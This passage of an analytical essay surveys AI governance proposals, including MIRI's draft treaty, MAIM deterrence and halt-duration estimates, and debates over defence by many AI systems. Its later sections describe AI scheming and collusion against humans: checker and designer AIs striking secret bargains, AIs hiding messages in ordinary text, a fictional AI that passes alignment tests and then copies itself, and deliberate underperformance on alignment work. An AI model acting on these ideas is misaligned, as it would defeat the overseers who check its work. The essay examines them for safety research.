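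Since then, governments have talked about AI more than they have restricted it. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Such a joint statement would have seemed unlikely ten years earlier, but it didn't oblige anyone to stop anything. A few days before, President Biden had ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the American government. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. The bills that members of Congress had introduced by the end of 2026 were not yet law.

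The American government acted much more forcefully in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. This shows that a state can interfere with the global supply of AI hardware when it wants to. But the restrictions are weak evidence for Critch's plan, because the motive was military and economic rivalry, and officials can agree to restrain a competitor far more easily than they can agree to restrain themselves.

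Policy has changed a little on gain-of-function research, Wentworth's own test case. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in China and other countries of concern, and suspended such funding in the United States until officials had written a new policy. Wentworth's argument would have led one to expect less, but the order applied only to US government funding and came five years after the start of a pandemic that had killed millions of people. A response that slow would be too late if AI gives as little warning as Yudkowsky expects.

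Yudkowsky has nevertheless come closer to Critch on who should act. In 2022 he dismissed the idea of humanity building emergency shutdown capabilities as a fairytale about a brighter world. In 2025 he and Soares called for a halt that many governments would have to agree on and enforce together, and that no company could carry out with its own AGI.

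## Stopping development by agreement or by threat

In item 4, Yudkowsky gave only one way to avoid the deadline, a complete worldwide stop to progress in both hardware and software. In 2022 he mentioned this mainly to show how far the world was from doing it. By 2025 he and MIRI were asking governments for such a stop.

Yudkowsky had moved some of the way by March 2023, when he called in Time magazine for a worldwide ban on large training runs and said that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated the ban. He later cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent, and said he did not expect governments to follow his advice. MIRI also began to turn from technical research towards policy in 2023. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that anyone with more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 should have to accept international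 monitoring.

### MIRI's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for MIRI's technical governance team, compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In the one Barnett and Scher favour, countries first build an "off switch" (the laws, institutions and equipment needed to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere) and later use it for a halt that could last decades. Building the switch commits nobody to using it, so Barnett and Scher hope that governments with other worries, such as terrorism, will help build it.

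In a "US national project", the American government races to build superintelligence and then uses it to shut down everybody else's projects. "Light touch" is roughly the present arrangement, with private companies in charge and little regulation. Under "threat of sabotage", the great powers hold AI back by threatening to wreck each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of each:

| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
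|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The two researchers assigned these ratings by judgement, without calculation. The low ratings for a halt also apply only to a halt that works. A halt that collapsed after ten years, with everyone racing to make up for lost time, would deserve much worse ratings.

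The US national project is a pivotal act performed by a state. Barnett and Scher call it reckless because America might lose its lead, start a war or fail to align the AI. Even an aligned superintelligence might not bring dominance, for instance because it couldn't stop another country from retaliating with nuclear weapons. So by 2025 people at MIRI were rejecting the plan that most resembled the one in item 6.

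### The draft agreement

In November 2025 four members of the same team published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries then join. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic a computer performs. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal everywhere. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Because many large models already exist and anyone can download some of them, the draft would also forbid further training of an existing model beyond 10²³ FLOP.

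The limits are strict enough that they would have made DeepSeek-V3 illegal, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose strict limits because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

To make the limits enforceable, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals own that many. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so somebody who hid a cluster just under the limit could reach the forbidden scale, but slowly. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Inspectors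 would watch with cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it accurately. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Old chips have to be found one cluster at a time. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

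The draft also restricts research. Countries would ban or supervise work on more efficient training methods, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips, while leaving applications such as medical diagnosis alone. Inspectors could interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, which is a manageable number to track, but that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

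Each government would punish its own citizens for breaking the rules. A government that broke them itself could face more monitoring, the loss of its AI hardware, or sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to explain the action publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and could not use it to take territory. Countries that never joined would face the same treatment, as would a country that had left after giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling its large clusters.

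The inspections have a major weakness, because the United States and China could each block a search of a suspected secret site on their own territory. Such a search needs the consent of the whole executive council, which at first consists of those two countries. An earlier version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has no such veto. It creates an agency with a 15-country council that can order a search by majority vote. That is better on paper, though it is hard to picture either power letting a majority of other countries send inspectors into its military bases. In the later draft, the two powers rely on their own spies and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. If those sources turn up something alarming and the other side refuses a search, the remaining options are sanctions and force.

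### What remains of the pivotal act

Scher and colleagues have dropped the requirement that made item 6 so demanding, which was to align an AGI before stopping the others. Governments would instead stop the others with inspectors, customs officers and, if necessary, aircraft. This is a concession to Critch, who argued in 2022 that institutions should do this work. They also describe how the halt might grow in stages, starting with joint declarations and hotlines, then adding confidential reports about each side's most important systems, and reaching binding limits only after the two powers had tested their inspection methods together.

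The agreement would still involve coercion, because a government that had signed nothing and sincerely believed superintelligence would benefit its people could lose its data centres to an airstrike. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, members don't have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but they must help those who do, or at least not get in the way. Anyone who objected to the pivotal act because it forces one group's judgement on everybody else can make much the same objection here, although this group is far larger and more accountable, and it would be stopping others from building something instead of building it first.

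A halt also does less than a pivotal act was meant to. It is only a delay, of the kind Raemon objected to, unless people use the time to make AI safe or the halt never has to end.

### Threats without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and without a way to check, each side would assume that the other was cheating. They rely instead on states' fear of each other. They expect that a state which saw a rival close to dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, and that every state, knowing this, would hold back. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine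 of mutual assured destruction.

A state would escalate in steps, starting with spying and covert sabotage, moving on to open cyberattacks, and bombing data centres only if everything else had failed. Hendrycks and colleagues call their plan a multipolar strategy. The term fits because several independent states can each stop the others, and none can decide alone. The plan also reverses the role of the pivotal act, since the threats are supposed to prevent a single actor from using AI to stop all the rest.

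Critics doubt that states would see a rival's progress in time, which is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Barnett and Scher add that a huge new training run is hard to hide, but a modest amount of further training on an existing model might make it dangerous and would give rivals hardly any warning. They suggest that states could make themselves easier to watch, as they did under the Treaty on Open Skies, which let members fly reconnaissance planes over each other's territory. That might well help, but the states would have to negotiate a treaty to do it.

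The red lines are also unclear. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that states can neither define nor monitor the point at which sabotage becomes justified. From outside, a data centre training a superintelligence looks much like one answering customers' questions. States could draw the line at a particular ability, such as a certain level of hacking skill, but a rival would probably learn that a model had crossed it only after training was over. A limit on computing power is cruder but much easier to apply before training starts, which is a good reason for the FLOP thresholds in the draft agreement.

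Sabotage also might not work more than once, because the victim of each attack learns where to strengthen its defences. Barnett and Scher worry that the attackers could run out of methods. They also point out that the projects' security would have to keep terrorists out but still be weak enough for rival governments to breach. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race, but acknowledges that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten each other only with missiles. The paper calls that situation dangerously unstable.

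In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that the threats will come with or without a doctrine, so states should agree on measures that make them less likely to end in war. This is a good answer to people who imagine that one country could race ahead in peace. It is less effective against MIRI, which accepts in its essay that states will act but argues that sabotage is a poor way to do so.

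Even a stable standoff might not prevent the catastrophe that Yudkowsky describes, because deterrence is aimed at a rival who wants to dominate. Barnett and Scher imagine the United States and China both credibly promising not to seek dominance, then both rushing to build superintelligence anyway because it is profitable. Neither would have a reason to attack the other unless it believed that the other's AI might escape control.

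Responding in time also gets harder every year. A threat works only if a state can notice a dangerous project and respond before the project succeeds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project needs 18 months to succeed, and a rival state needs four months to notice it and another four to respond. The rival has ten months to spare. If better algorithms cut the 18 months to six within a year, the rival's response would come two months too late.

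### How long a halt lasts

Better algorithms would wear away a treaty in the same way, and a short formula shows how fast. Suppose a dangerous training run needs T operations today, and the largest site that anyone can hide can perform C operations. If algorithms improve g-fold a year, the same result needs only T/gᵗ operations after t years. The halt fails when that number falls to C, so it holds for

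t = ln(T/C) / ln(g) years.

If a dangerous run needs a thousand times more compute than a hidden site can supply, the halt lasts about 6 years at g = 3 and 17 years at g = 1.5. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows T.

Scher and colleagues take the figure of 3 from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been falling. Their uncertainty range was from a little under 2 to about 5. Roodman and Bye reported in 2026 that the cost of running a model at a given level was falling 13-fold a year, but this is a different measure, because it also reflects cheaper chips and small models that learn from large ones. If g turned out to be 13, the thousandfold margin would last less than three years.

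The draft agreement allows a slightly more concrete calculation. Suppose that a dangerous run needs 10²⁷ FLOP (another invented figure), and that a hidden site trains for one year at the speed Scher and colleagues assume:

| Largest hidden site | g = 3 | g = 1.5 | g = 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7 years | 19 years | 112 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 years | 9 years | 51 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 1 year | 3 years | 17 years |

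At g = 3, better detection that makes the largest hidden site ten times smaller extends the halt by only about two years. Slowing research from g = 3 to g = 1.5 makes the halt last 2.7 times as long, whatever the site's size. For a thousandfold margin to last the century that Yudkowsky asks for, algorithms could improve by no more than about 7 percent a year. Limits on computing power alone can't slow progress that much, so a long halt has to restrict research too. Scher and colleagues, who support a halt, say they dislike restricting research.

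To avoid this, the coalition's technical staff could lower the limits as algorithms improve, which the draft allows. But at g = 3, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would soon need to check people's home computers.

Item 4 requires hardware progress to stop as well. If the hidden site's chips improve by a factor of h each year, ln(g) in the formula becomes ln(g × h). At h = 1.4, the 17 years shrink to about 9. The draft therefore also forbids research into faster chips, which would use less electricity for the same work and be easier to hide.

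A single discovery would also shorten a halt by more when research is slow. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7. A discovery of that size would shorten a halt by less than two years at g = 3 and by almost five years at g = 1.5. A new approach that needed very little computing power could end the halt at once, and a few people with ordinary computers might find one without any inspector noticing.

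Nobody knows how low g could go. Researchers achieved the past rate with free publication, enormous budgets and plenty of chips for experiments, and a halt would take away most of that. Governments have also controlled dangerous knowledge before. Under America's Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone writes it down, and from 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. But inspectors can also look for the uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon requires, whereas a better training algorithm is only text.

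AI systems could keep g high by doing the research themselves. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem able to help much in developing superintelligence. They warned that once models could, inspectors would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is far more intrusive. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the leading companies' research, so a halt that began then would probably have needed those controls from the start.

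### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government had adopted anything like the draft agreement. In the United States, the closest proposal was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development (Reason magazine, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, November 2026).

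*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three milder proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a halt, because it would let the government order companies to limit how fast their systems' abilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

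China's economic planning agency promised in November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that an explosion in machine intelligence could threaten human survival.

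This is more than most people would have predicted in 2022, but a law in one country doesn't remove the deadline. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, though public data for 2026 suggest it could take closer to three. They think a pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years. The hardest step would be for each country to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Promises about domestic legislation and essays in party journals don't show that either government is ready to do that.

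### One authority or several

A halt that covered every country would make the world unipolar with respect to AI, but it would not necessarily create a singleton in Bostrom's sense, which requires a single agency at the top. The council in the draft agreement has two members, the United States and China, each with a veto and a nuclear arsenal. If they disagreed, no higher authority could settle the dispute, and nothing in the agreement could force either to comply. Most other countries would hardly notice the difference between this council and a singleton, because the two powers could refuse their requests to change the rules and could attack a country that built a forbidden data centre.

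The 15-country council in the draft from If Anyone Builds It is closer to a single agency, since a majority could overrule any one member. It would still govern only AI, but that limit might mean less over time. If most of an economy came to run on AI, an authority that could switch off the chips would control much more than AI research, and it could become a singleton without anyone having voted for one.

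Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but they answer that without an agreement, control of an aligned superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people. That comparison favours the halt if superintelligence is coming soon and somebody can control it. Anyone who thinks both are unlikely will find little in it to ease their worries about surveillance.

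Deterrence requires no single authority, but it leaves every decision to frightened governments with incomplete information. In practice the two approaches would probably operate together, because deterrence needs inspections and agreed limits to be stable, and the draft agreement can enforce its inspections only through sanctions and the threat of force.

### The way out

While a halt holds, items 6, 7 and 9 don't apply. Governments are already stopping the other builders, so nobody has to stop them by running a powerful AI that could kill everyone. The deadline in item 4 then depends on how quickly enforcement decays, which is a great improvement because governments can do something about decay. The technical items are as true as before, but people would have years or decades to work on the problems they describe.

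Alignment researchers would still have to finish their work before the halt failed. Scher and colleagues give no date for lifting the restrictions, but suggest doing so once researchers have a record of solving problems over several years, experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. Barnett and Scher also mention other uses for the time, such as finding ways to raise human intelligence so that smarter people could take over the problem.

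The last years of a halt could be the most dangerous. As hidden projects became more plausible, each government would have to weigh the risk that somebody else was already building a superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building one itself. Scher and colleagues foresee this choice. It would recreate the earlier race, with better algorithms and less trust.

Even if the halt produced new alignment methods, governments could not simply lift the restrictions. Suppose that algorithms had improved a thousandfold in the meantime. A dangerous training run would then need a thousandth of the computing power, so far more actors could carry one out, and some of them might not use the new methods. Somebody would have to keep enforcing limits unless the methods were so cheap and useful that everybody adopted them, or the world had become much harder to attack.

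Scher and colleagues would end the halt with a single, globally monitored project that develops advanced AI slowly. It would have no competitors and no fixed deadline, which is close to what Yudkowsky says ordinary science would need. But if the project succeeded, its members would have an aligned superintelligence while others could soon build a misaligned one, and they would have to decide whether to use theirs to prevent that.

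## Defence by many AI systems

A single monitored project with an aligned superintelligence would have to decide what to do about everyone who might later build a misaligned one. Some researchers think it might not have to do anything drastic, because many people can have powerful AI as long as the systems that behave well contain the few that don't. In the hazard model, this containment raises *d*, the share of misaligned systems that are stopped, without limiting the number of capable actors.

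### Free energy

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano suggests that aligned AIs could consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. He doesn't elaborate, but the phrase seems to cover anything valuable that a clever new AI could easily exploit, such as poorly guarded computers, software flaws, and well-paid work that few others can do.

An AI that escapes into a world with no others of its strength can break into computers that nobody so skilled has ever attacked, run copies of itself on them, and sell work that nobody else can do as cheaply. It can spend the money on more computers. But if thousands of aligned AIs of the same strength are already at work, they have found most of the security holes, and competition has pushed the price of AI work down towards the cost of running the machines. The escaped AI can still steal and earn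 a little, but it has no special advantage.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the escaped AI starts with a fraction s of the defenders' computing power, and that this fraction doubles every D months. It draws level after

t = D × log₂(1/s) months.

If a hostile AI starts with a thousandth of the defenders' computing power and doubles its power relative to theirs every month, it draws level in about ten months. If competition slows the doubling to once a year, it needs about ten years, and somebody would very probably notice it before then. If it grows no faster than the defenders, it never catches up. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out attacks that need hardly any resources.

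Christiano uses similar reasoning against the nanotechnology stories in Yudkowsky's list. He argues that by the time some AI can overpower everyone with nanotechnology, earlier AIs will either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have greatly advanced human research. In the second case, the defenders would also know a lot about nanotechnology. This argument is plausible only if AI improves gradually.

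The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy shares some of Christiano's dislike of the phrase "pivotal act" and prefers the term "AI defense system" for a defence against unaligned AI. The term covers a defence by one machine or many, whether sudden or gradual. It still implies that somebody has to design an aligned AI capable enough to be useful in the defence, which is easy to forget when discussing markets and competition.

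*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a forum study from July 2025, raises two doubts about free energy. First, law-abiding AIs can take only legal opportunities, which leaves theft and fraud open to a rogue AI. Second, an AI might need very little money to take over, in which case competition wouldn't slow it much. The study also points out that companies already pursue every profitable opportunity they can find, so safety researchers have little to add.

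### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

*AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) proposes using AI more broadly, for everything that makes people better at handling dangerous AI, including securing software, watching for rogue systems, detecting manipulation, developing cheap tests for new diseases, and designing inspection equipment that governments could trust. Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important use. He also lists free energy among the ways AI could help, but doubts that it is the best place for safety efforts.

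Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the first, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research faster. In the second, safe AI systems improve people's defences and understanding of alignment. This makes it safe to use a more capable generation, which does the safety work better. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it. If only human researchers work on safety while AI works on capability, Carlsmith expects people to lose control quickly unless they hold AI development back for a long time.

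In the second loop, many people and systems can each make a small improvement, without any single dramatic step. Carlsmith calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts" and thinks it could be enough even in a world where doom is otherwise the default.

The plan works best in what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Better precautions widen the sweet spot, and AI can help improve them. If people can slow AI development for only a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case for using that time inside the sweet spot, when each month of delay allows much more safety work. But he warns that a plan to race to the brink and then stop will make people suspect that nobody will stop. He also admits that earlier pauses might make later ones easier, because governments would have had practice.

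Yudkowsky's item 7 challenges this plan, although it concerns a single act. If no amount of work by AIs that can't take over would stop the next builder, the sweet spot doesn't exist. Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously. He also worries that AI may pass through the sweet spot too fast for anyone to use it, or that people may fail to get useful work out of the systems they have. An AI might do good work on chip design and deliberately poor work on alignment, and its overseers might not be able to tell. An AI given access to a country's networks to defend them would also have a chance to attack them.

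Carlsmith still thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI labour before making a serious attempt to use it. He contrasts this with the view of MIRI's leaders, who, as he understands them, think people should first raise human intelligence and then leave alignment to the smarter humans. That would probably take decades, so it would require a long halt to AI development, and Carlsmith is pessimistic about getting one.

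### The balance between attack and defence

Whether many good AIs can contain a bad one depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning the effort needed for an attack to succeed compared with the effort needed to stop it. Suppose it takes k dollars to stop an attack that costs one dollar. Defenders with a thousand times the attacker's resources will win if k is below a thousand and lose if it is above.

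For some attacks k could be enormous. If a laboratory that costs $1 million could produce a new pandemic, and protecting people from it cost $100 for each of 8 billion people, k would be 800,000. For hacking it could be far smaller, since a programmer who fixes a flaw once can send the fix to every computer that has it. (The dollar figures are only illustrative.)

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* estimates the balance for several types of attack. The study describes its own ratings as speculative:

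| Type of attack | Balance in 2025 | What AI could add to attack | What AI could add to defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Strongly favours attackers | Rapid design of new pathogens | Faster detection, vaccine production in many places |
| Cyber | Moderately favours attackers | Discovery of software flaws, AI that copies itself | Proofs that code is secure, automatic repairs |
| Persuasion of the public | Unclear, may favour attackers | Propaganda on a huge scale | Tools that check claims |
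| Persuasion of one person | Unclear | Arguments aimed at that person's weaknesses | AI advisers that detect manipulation |
| Military and physical | Depends on the situation | Better drones, new weapons | Surveillance, faster response, lasers |

Defenders have the best long-term prospects in cybersecurity. In formal verification, a programmer writes a mathematical proof that a program does exactly what its specification requires. This was once too slow for most software, but AI could do much of the work. Carlsmith thinks this could in principle transform computer security worldwide. The study expresses less confidence about how far verification can scale and how quickly people would adopt it. A proof also covers only what the specification mentions, so it wouldn't stop somebody from bribing an employee for a password.

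Biological defence is harder because immunity can't be distributed like a software update. Even if an AI designed a vaccine in an hour, factories would have to make billions of doses and nurses would have to give them. The study mentions vaccines that spread from person to person, which would be much faster, but it is doubtful that governments would allow them or that the public would accept them.

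Persuasion is the least understood type of attack. An AI adviser could warn an official that a caller was manipulating them, but the official would have to trust the adviser more than the caller, and nobody knows whether a clever enough argument can overcome a strong conviction. In military defence, much depends on how fast armies can buy new equipment, since a laser that shoots down drones is no use if it arrives two years after they do.

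Better defensive technology doesn't always shift the balance towards defenders, partly because attackers adapt. If banks become impossible to hack, thieves may try to scam the customers by phone instead. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that people overestimate how easily innovation alone can give defenders an advantage.

Several imperfect defences can be very effective together. If an attack has to pass three independent layers and each layer stops 80 percent of attacks, only 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, get through. But that figure applies only to routes that have all three layers. If four routes to a takeover have three layers and a fifth has one, a clever attacker will choose the fifth and succeed 20 percent of the time. The study calls a version of this point the "single domain theorem". The whole defence fails if attackers can win in one domain and winning there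 is enough for a takeover.

The study illustrates layered defence with a fictional logistics AI, LogiCore-7, which hides its real goal and passes its makers' alignment tests. After its release, it copies itself into other systems and breaks into the controls of partner warehouses. A separate security system detects the unusual network traffic, another monitor detects how much computing power the AI is using, and people disconnect it in time. The scenario shows the purpose of independent monitors, but it favours the defenders because LogiCore-7 leaves clear traces and moves slowly enough for a committee to respond.

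### Byrnes's case against

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that even powerful, good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. His reasons are that attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust good AGIs enough to let them act, the defenders may lack resources, and sometimes the only adequate defence is to prevent the bad AGI from existing. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

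The attacker's choice of target makes the first problem worse. Defenders have to protect water supplies, hospitals, power stations and every other essential system, while an attacker can search for the least protected one. A rogue AI may also accept damage that its opponents can't. If it doesn't need breathable air or farmland, it can threaten both, and the defenders have to give in or let the people they are protecting die. Early rogue AIs would be more constrained because they would still need people to run power stations and chip factories.

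Defenders also have to obey the law. A security company can protect its clients' machines but can't legally break into a stranger's computer to delete a rogue AI. The police can do more, but usually only after a crime and inside their own country. An army that destroyed a data centre abroad might start a war. A rogue AI can ignore these limits. If it found a legal way to gain power, the police would also have no grounds for stopping it.

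*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* considers how the owner of a rogue AI might respond. A company that discovers its AI is out of control will probably welcome help. But the owner may refuse to believe the AI is dangerous, or may want it to take over because they think it would run the world well. Such an AI could be perfectly aligned with its owner and still be a disaster for everyone else. More reliable alignment techniques wouldn't help, and might make the owner more confident.

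Lack of trust is a problem even when the law allows a defensive AI to act. Suppose the AI tells a government that the only way to stop an attack is to shut down the national power grid within ten minutes. Officials who can't check the claim might reasonably refuse, since a misaligned AI would have reason to make the same claim. If they let the AI act without approval, they give it the ability to cause a blackout at any time.

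Byrnes therefore thinks the only feasible ways to prevent out-of-control AGIs may be extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI. They could use friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning their owners can't correct them or switch them off. Or they could build an enormous defence system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. He considers all three unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AGI so aggressively.

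The first of these measures is an enforced halt or a pivotal act, depending on who carries it out. The second requires getting alignment right on the first try, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. The third works only if enough people survive the catastrophe to learn from it. So if Byrnes is right, defence by many AI systems doesn't let anyone avoid the difficulties in Yudkowsky's list for long.

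### What defenders have in their favour

Defenders start earlier and have more resources. They can openly buy factories, hire staff, ask governments for help and appeal to the public, while a rogue AI has to hide. In an online exchange with Yudkowsky, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could use limited AIs to plan and build physical defences before any dangerous system existed, and test them with mock attacks. The defenders would also already hold much of what a later attacker would need. When Yudkowsky asked how weak systems could "flip the tables", Drexler answered that they would instead make the existing situation hard to overturn.

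Defence by many AI systems is a good answer to the claim that only a sudden act can work. It answers Byrnes less convincingly, because the defenders have to guess which defences they will need. They can't prepare for types of weapon nobody has thought of, although their AIs may think of some before an attacker does. They also have to pay for protection against attacks that may never come, which governments often find hard to justify.

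The problem of trust may be easier to solve for narrow tasks. Antivirus programs already delete files, and banks' systems block suspicious payments, without waiting for approval. People accept this because the programs are usually right and mistakes are easy to reverse. A defensive AI could have similar permission to isolate an infected computer, while people decide on any larger action. This arrangement would still be too slow against an attack that took only minutes and required a drastic response.

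Byrnes's case is therefore much stronger for pandemics than for hacking. Many good AIs could well be enough to defend against an ordinary escape over the internet. But an attacker needs only one undefended route, so good cybersecurity doesn't make up for a failure to defend against biological attacks.

### Whether the AIs would take people's side

The defending AIs discussed so far have been aligned. In items 34 and 35 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky replies to people who hope that humans will be safe even if none of the AIs are aligned, because the AIs have different goals and will keep one another in check.

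In item 34, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He argues that the natural outcome is for the twenty to cooperate with each other and leave people out. They can make reliable agreements because each can reason about how the others work, but people can't take part because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

Item 35 applies this to schemes in which one AI checks another's work. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that designs nanomachines secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the AI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer can commit itself to sharing the universe equally with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify the commitment, it approves the design, and neither AI warns people.

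*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes how AIs might make such a bargain. Ideally, they would read each other's code, negotiate shares of the future according to their strength, and adopt a combined goal. But an AI's values may not exist as a neat formula, and an AI could lie about which code it was running. According to the essay, this much cooperation is unlikely while AIs are at roughly human level.

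AIs might not need exotic methods to coordinate against people. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares people to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The two powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet constantly and understand each other's hints, so they soon discover the tribe's scheme and settle the matter between themselves. AIs could talk to each other far faster than people could follow, and might hide messages in ordinary text. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs no smarter than people could have the advantage if they coordinated, because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources.

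Suppose twenty AIs could take over if all of them kept their plot secret, and each would then get a twentieth of everything. If one AI joins and each of the other nineteen independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping quiet, the plot has a 0.95¹⁹ chance of succeeding, or about 38 percent. The AI's average gain from joining is then about 2 percent of everything. An AI that cares about its average gain would do better to report the plot if people reliably offered more than that.

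Yudkowsky would dispute the word "independently". If the twenty AIs reason alike, each can expect the others to decide as it does, so either all of them join the plot or none do. If all join, each can expect 5 percent. People would also have to make a promise that a superintelligence believed, even though they might be tempted to break it once the danger was over. The calculation gives some hope if the AIs differ a great deal, but very little if they are copies of the same model.

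In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler recommends this kind of variety. He argues that collusion usually gets harder when there are more participants and they differ in knowledge, situation and role, particularly if some have the job of finding fault with the others. Developers could also wipe an AI's memory between tasks, so that it had no future relationship with the others to protect.

Christiano doubts item 35 for other reasons, though he says he may have misunderstood it. He expects early AIs to be so messy that they can understand each other only by watching what they do, much as people would. He also says realistic schemes don't depend on rewarding AIs for betraying each other. Developers can instead train many versions of a critic and keep whichever raises the most convincing objections to another AI's proposals. Training would then weed out critics that kept quiet. This works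 only for flaws that people recognise once somebody points them out, and a critic that behaved well during training might start to collude later, when a plot could succeed.

A commenter on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* thinks that partly aligned AIs would form a coalition around human interests, as the democracies did in the Second World War, and that the other AIs would form a rival one. Humans would then have a chance of winning, where otherwise they would have none, but the conflict might still kill a great many people. This defence requires some of the AIs to be at least partly aligned.

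Items 34 and 35 therefore give strong reasons to doubt that misaligned AIs will make each other harmless, but only weak reasons to doubt that aligned AIs could contain a few misaligned ones if most strong AIs were aligned. Which situation arises depends largely on whether alignment failures are independent. If most companies share a training method with a hidden flaw, there may be no aligned AIs to contain the misaligned ones.

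### When every AI does what its owner wants

AIs would still pose serious dangers even if they obeyed their owners perfectly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that several aligned AIs could fail to reach a bargain and fight a catastrophic war on their owners' behalf. Yudkowsky fears the opposite problem, that AIs would cooperate with each other too well.

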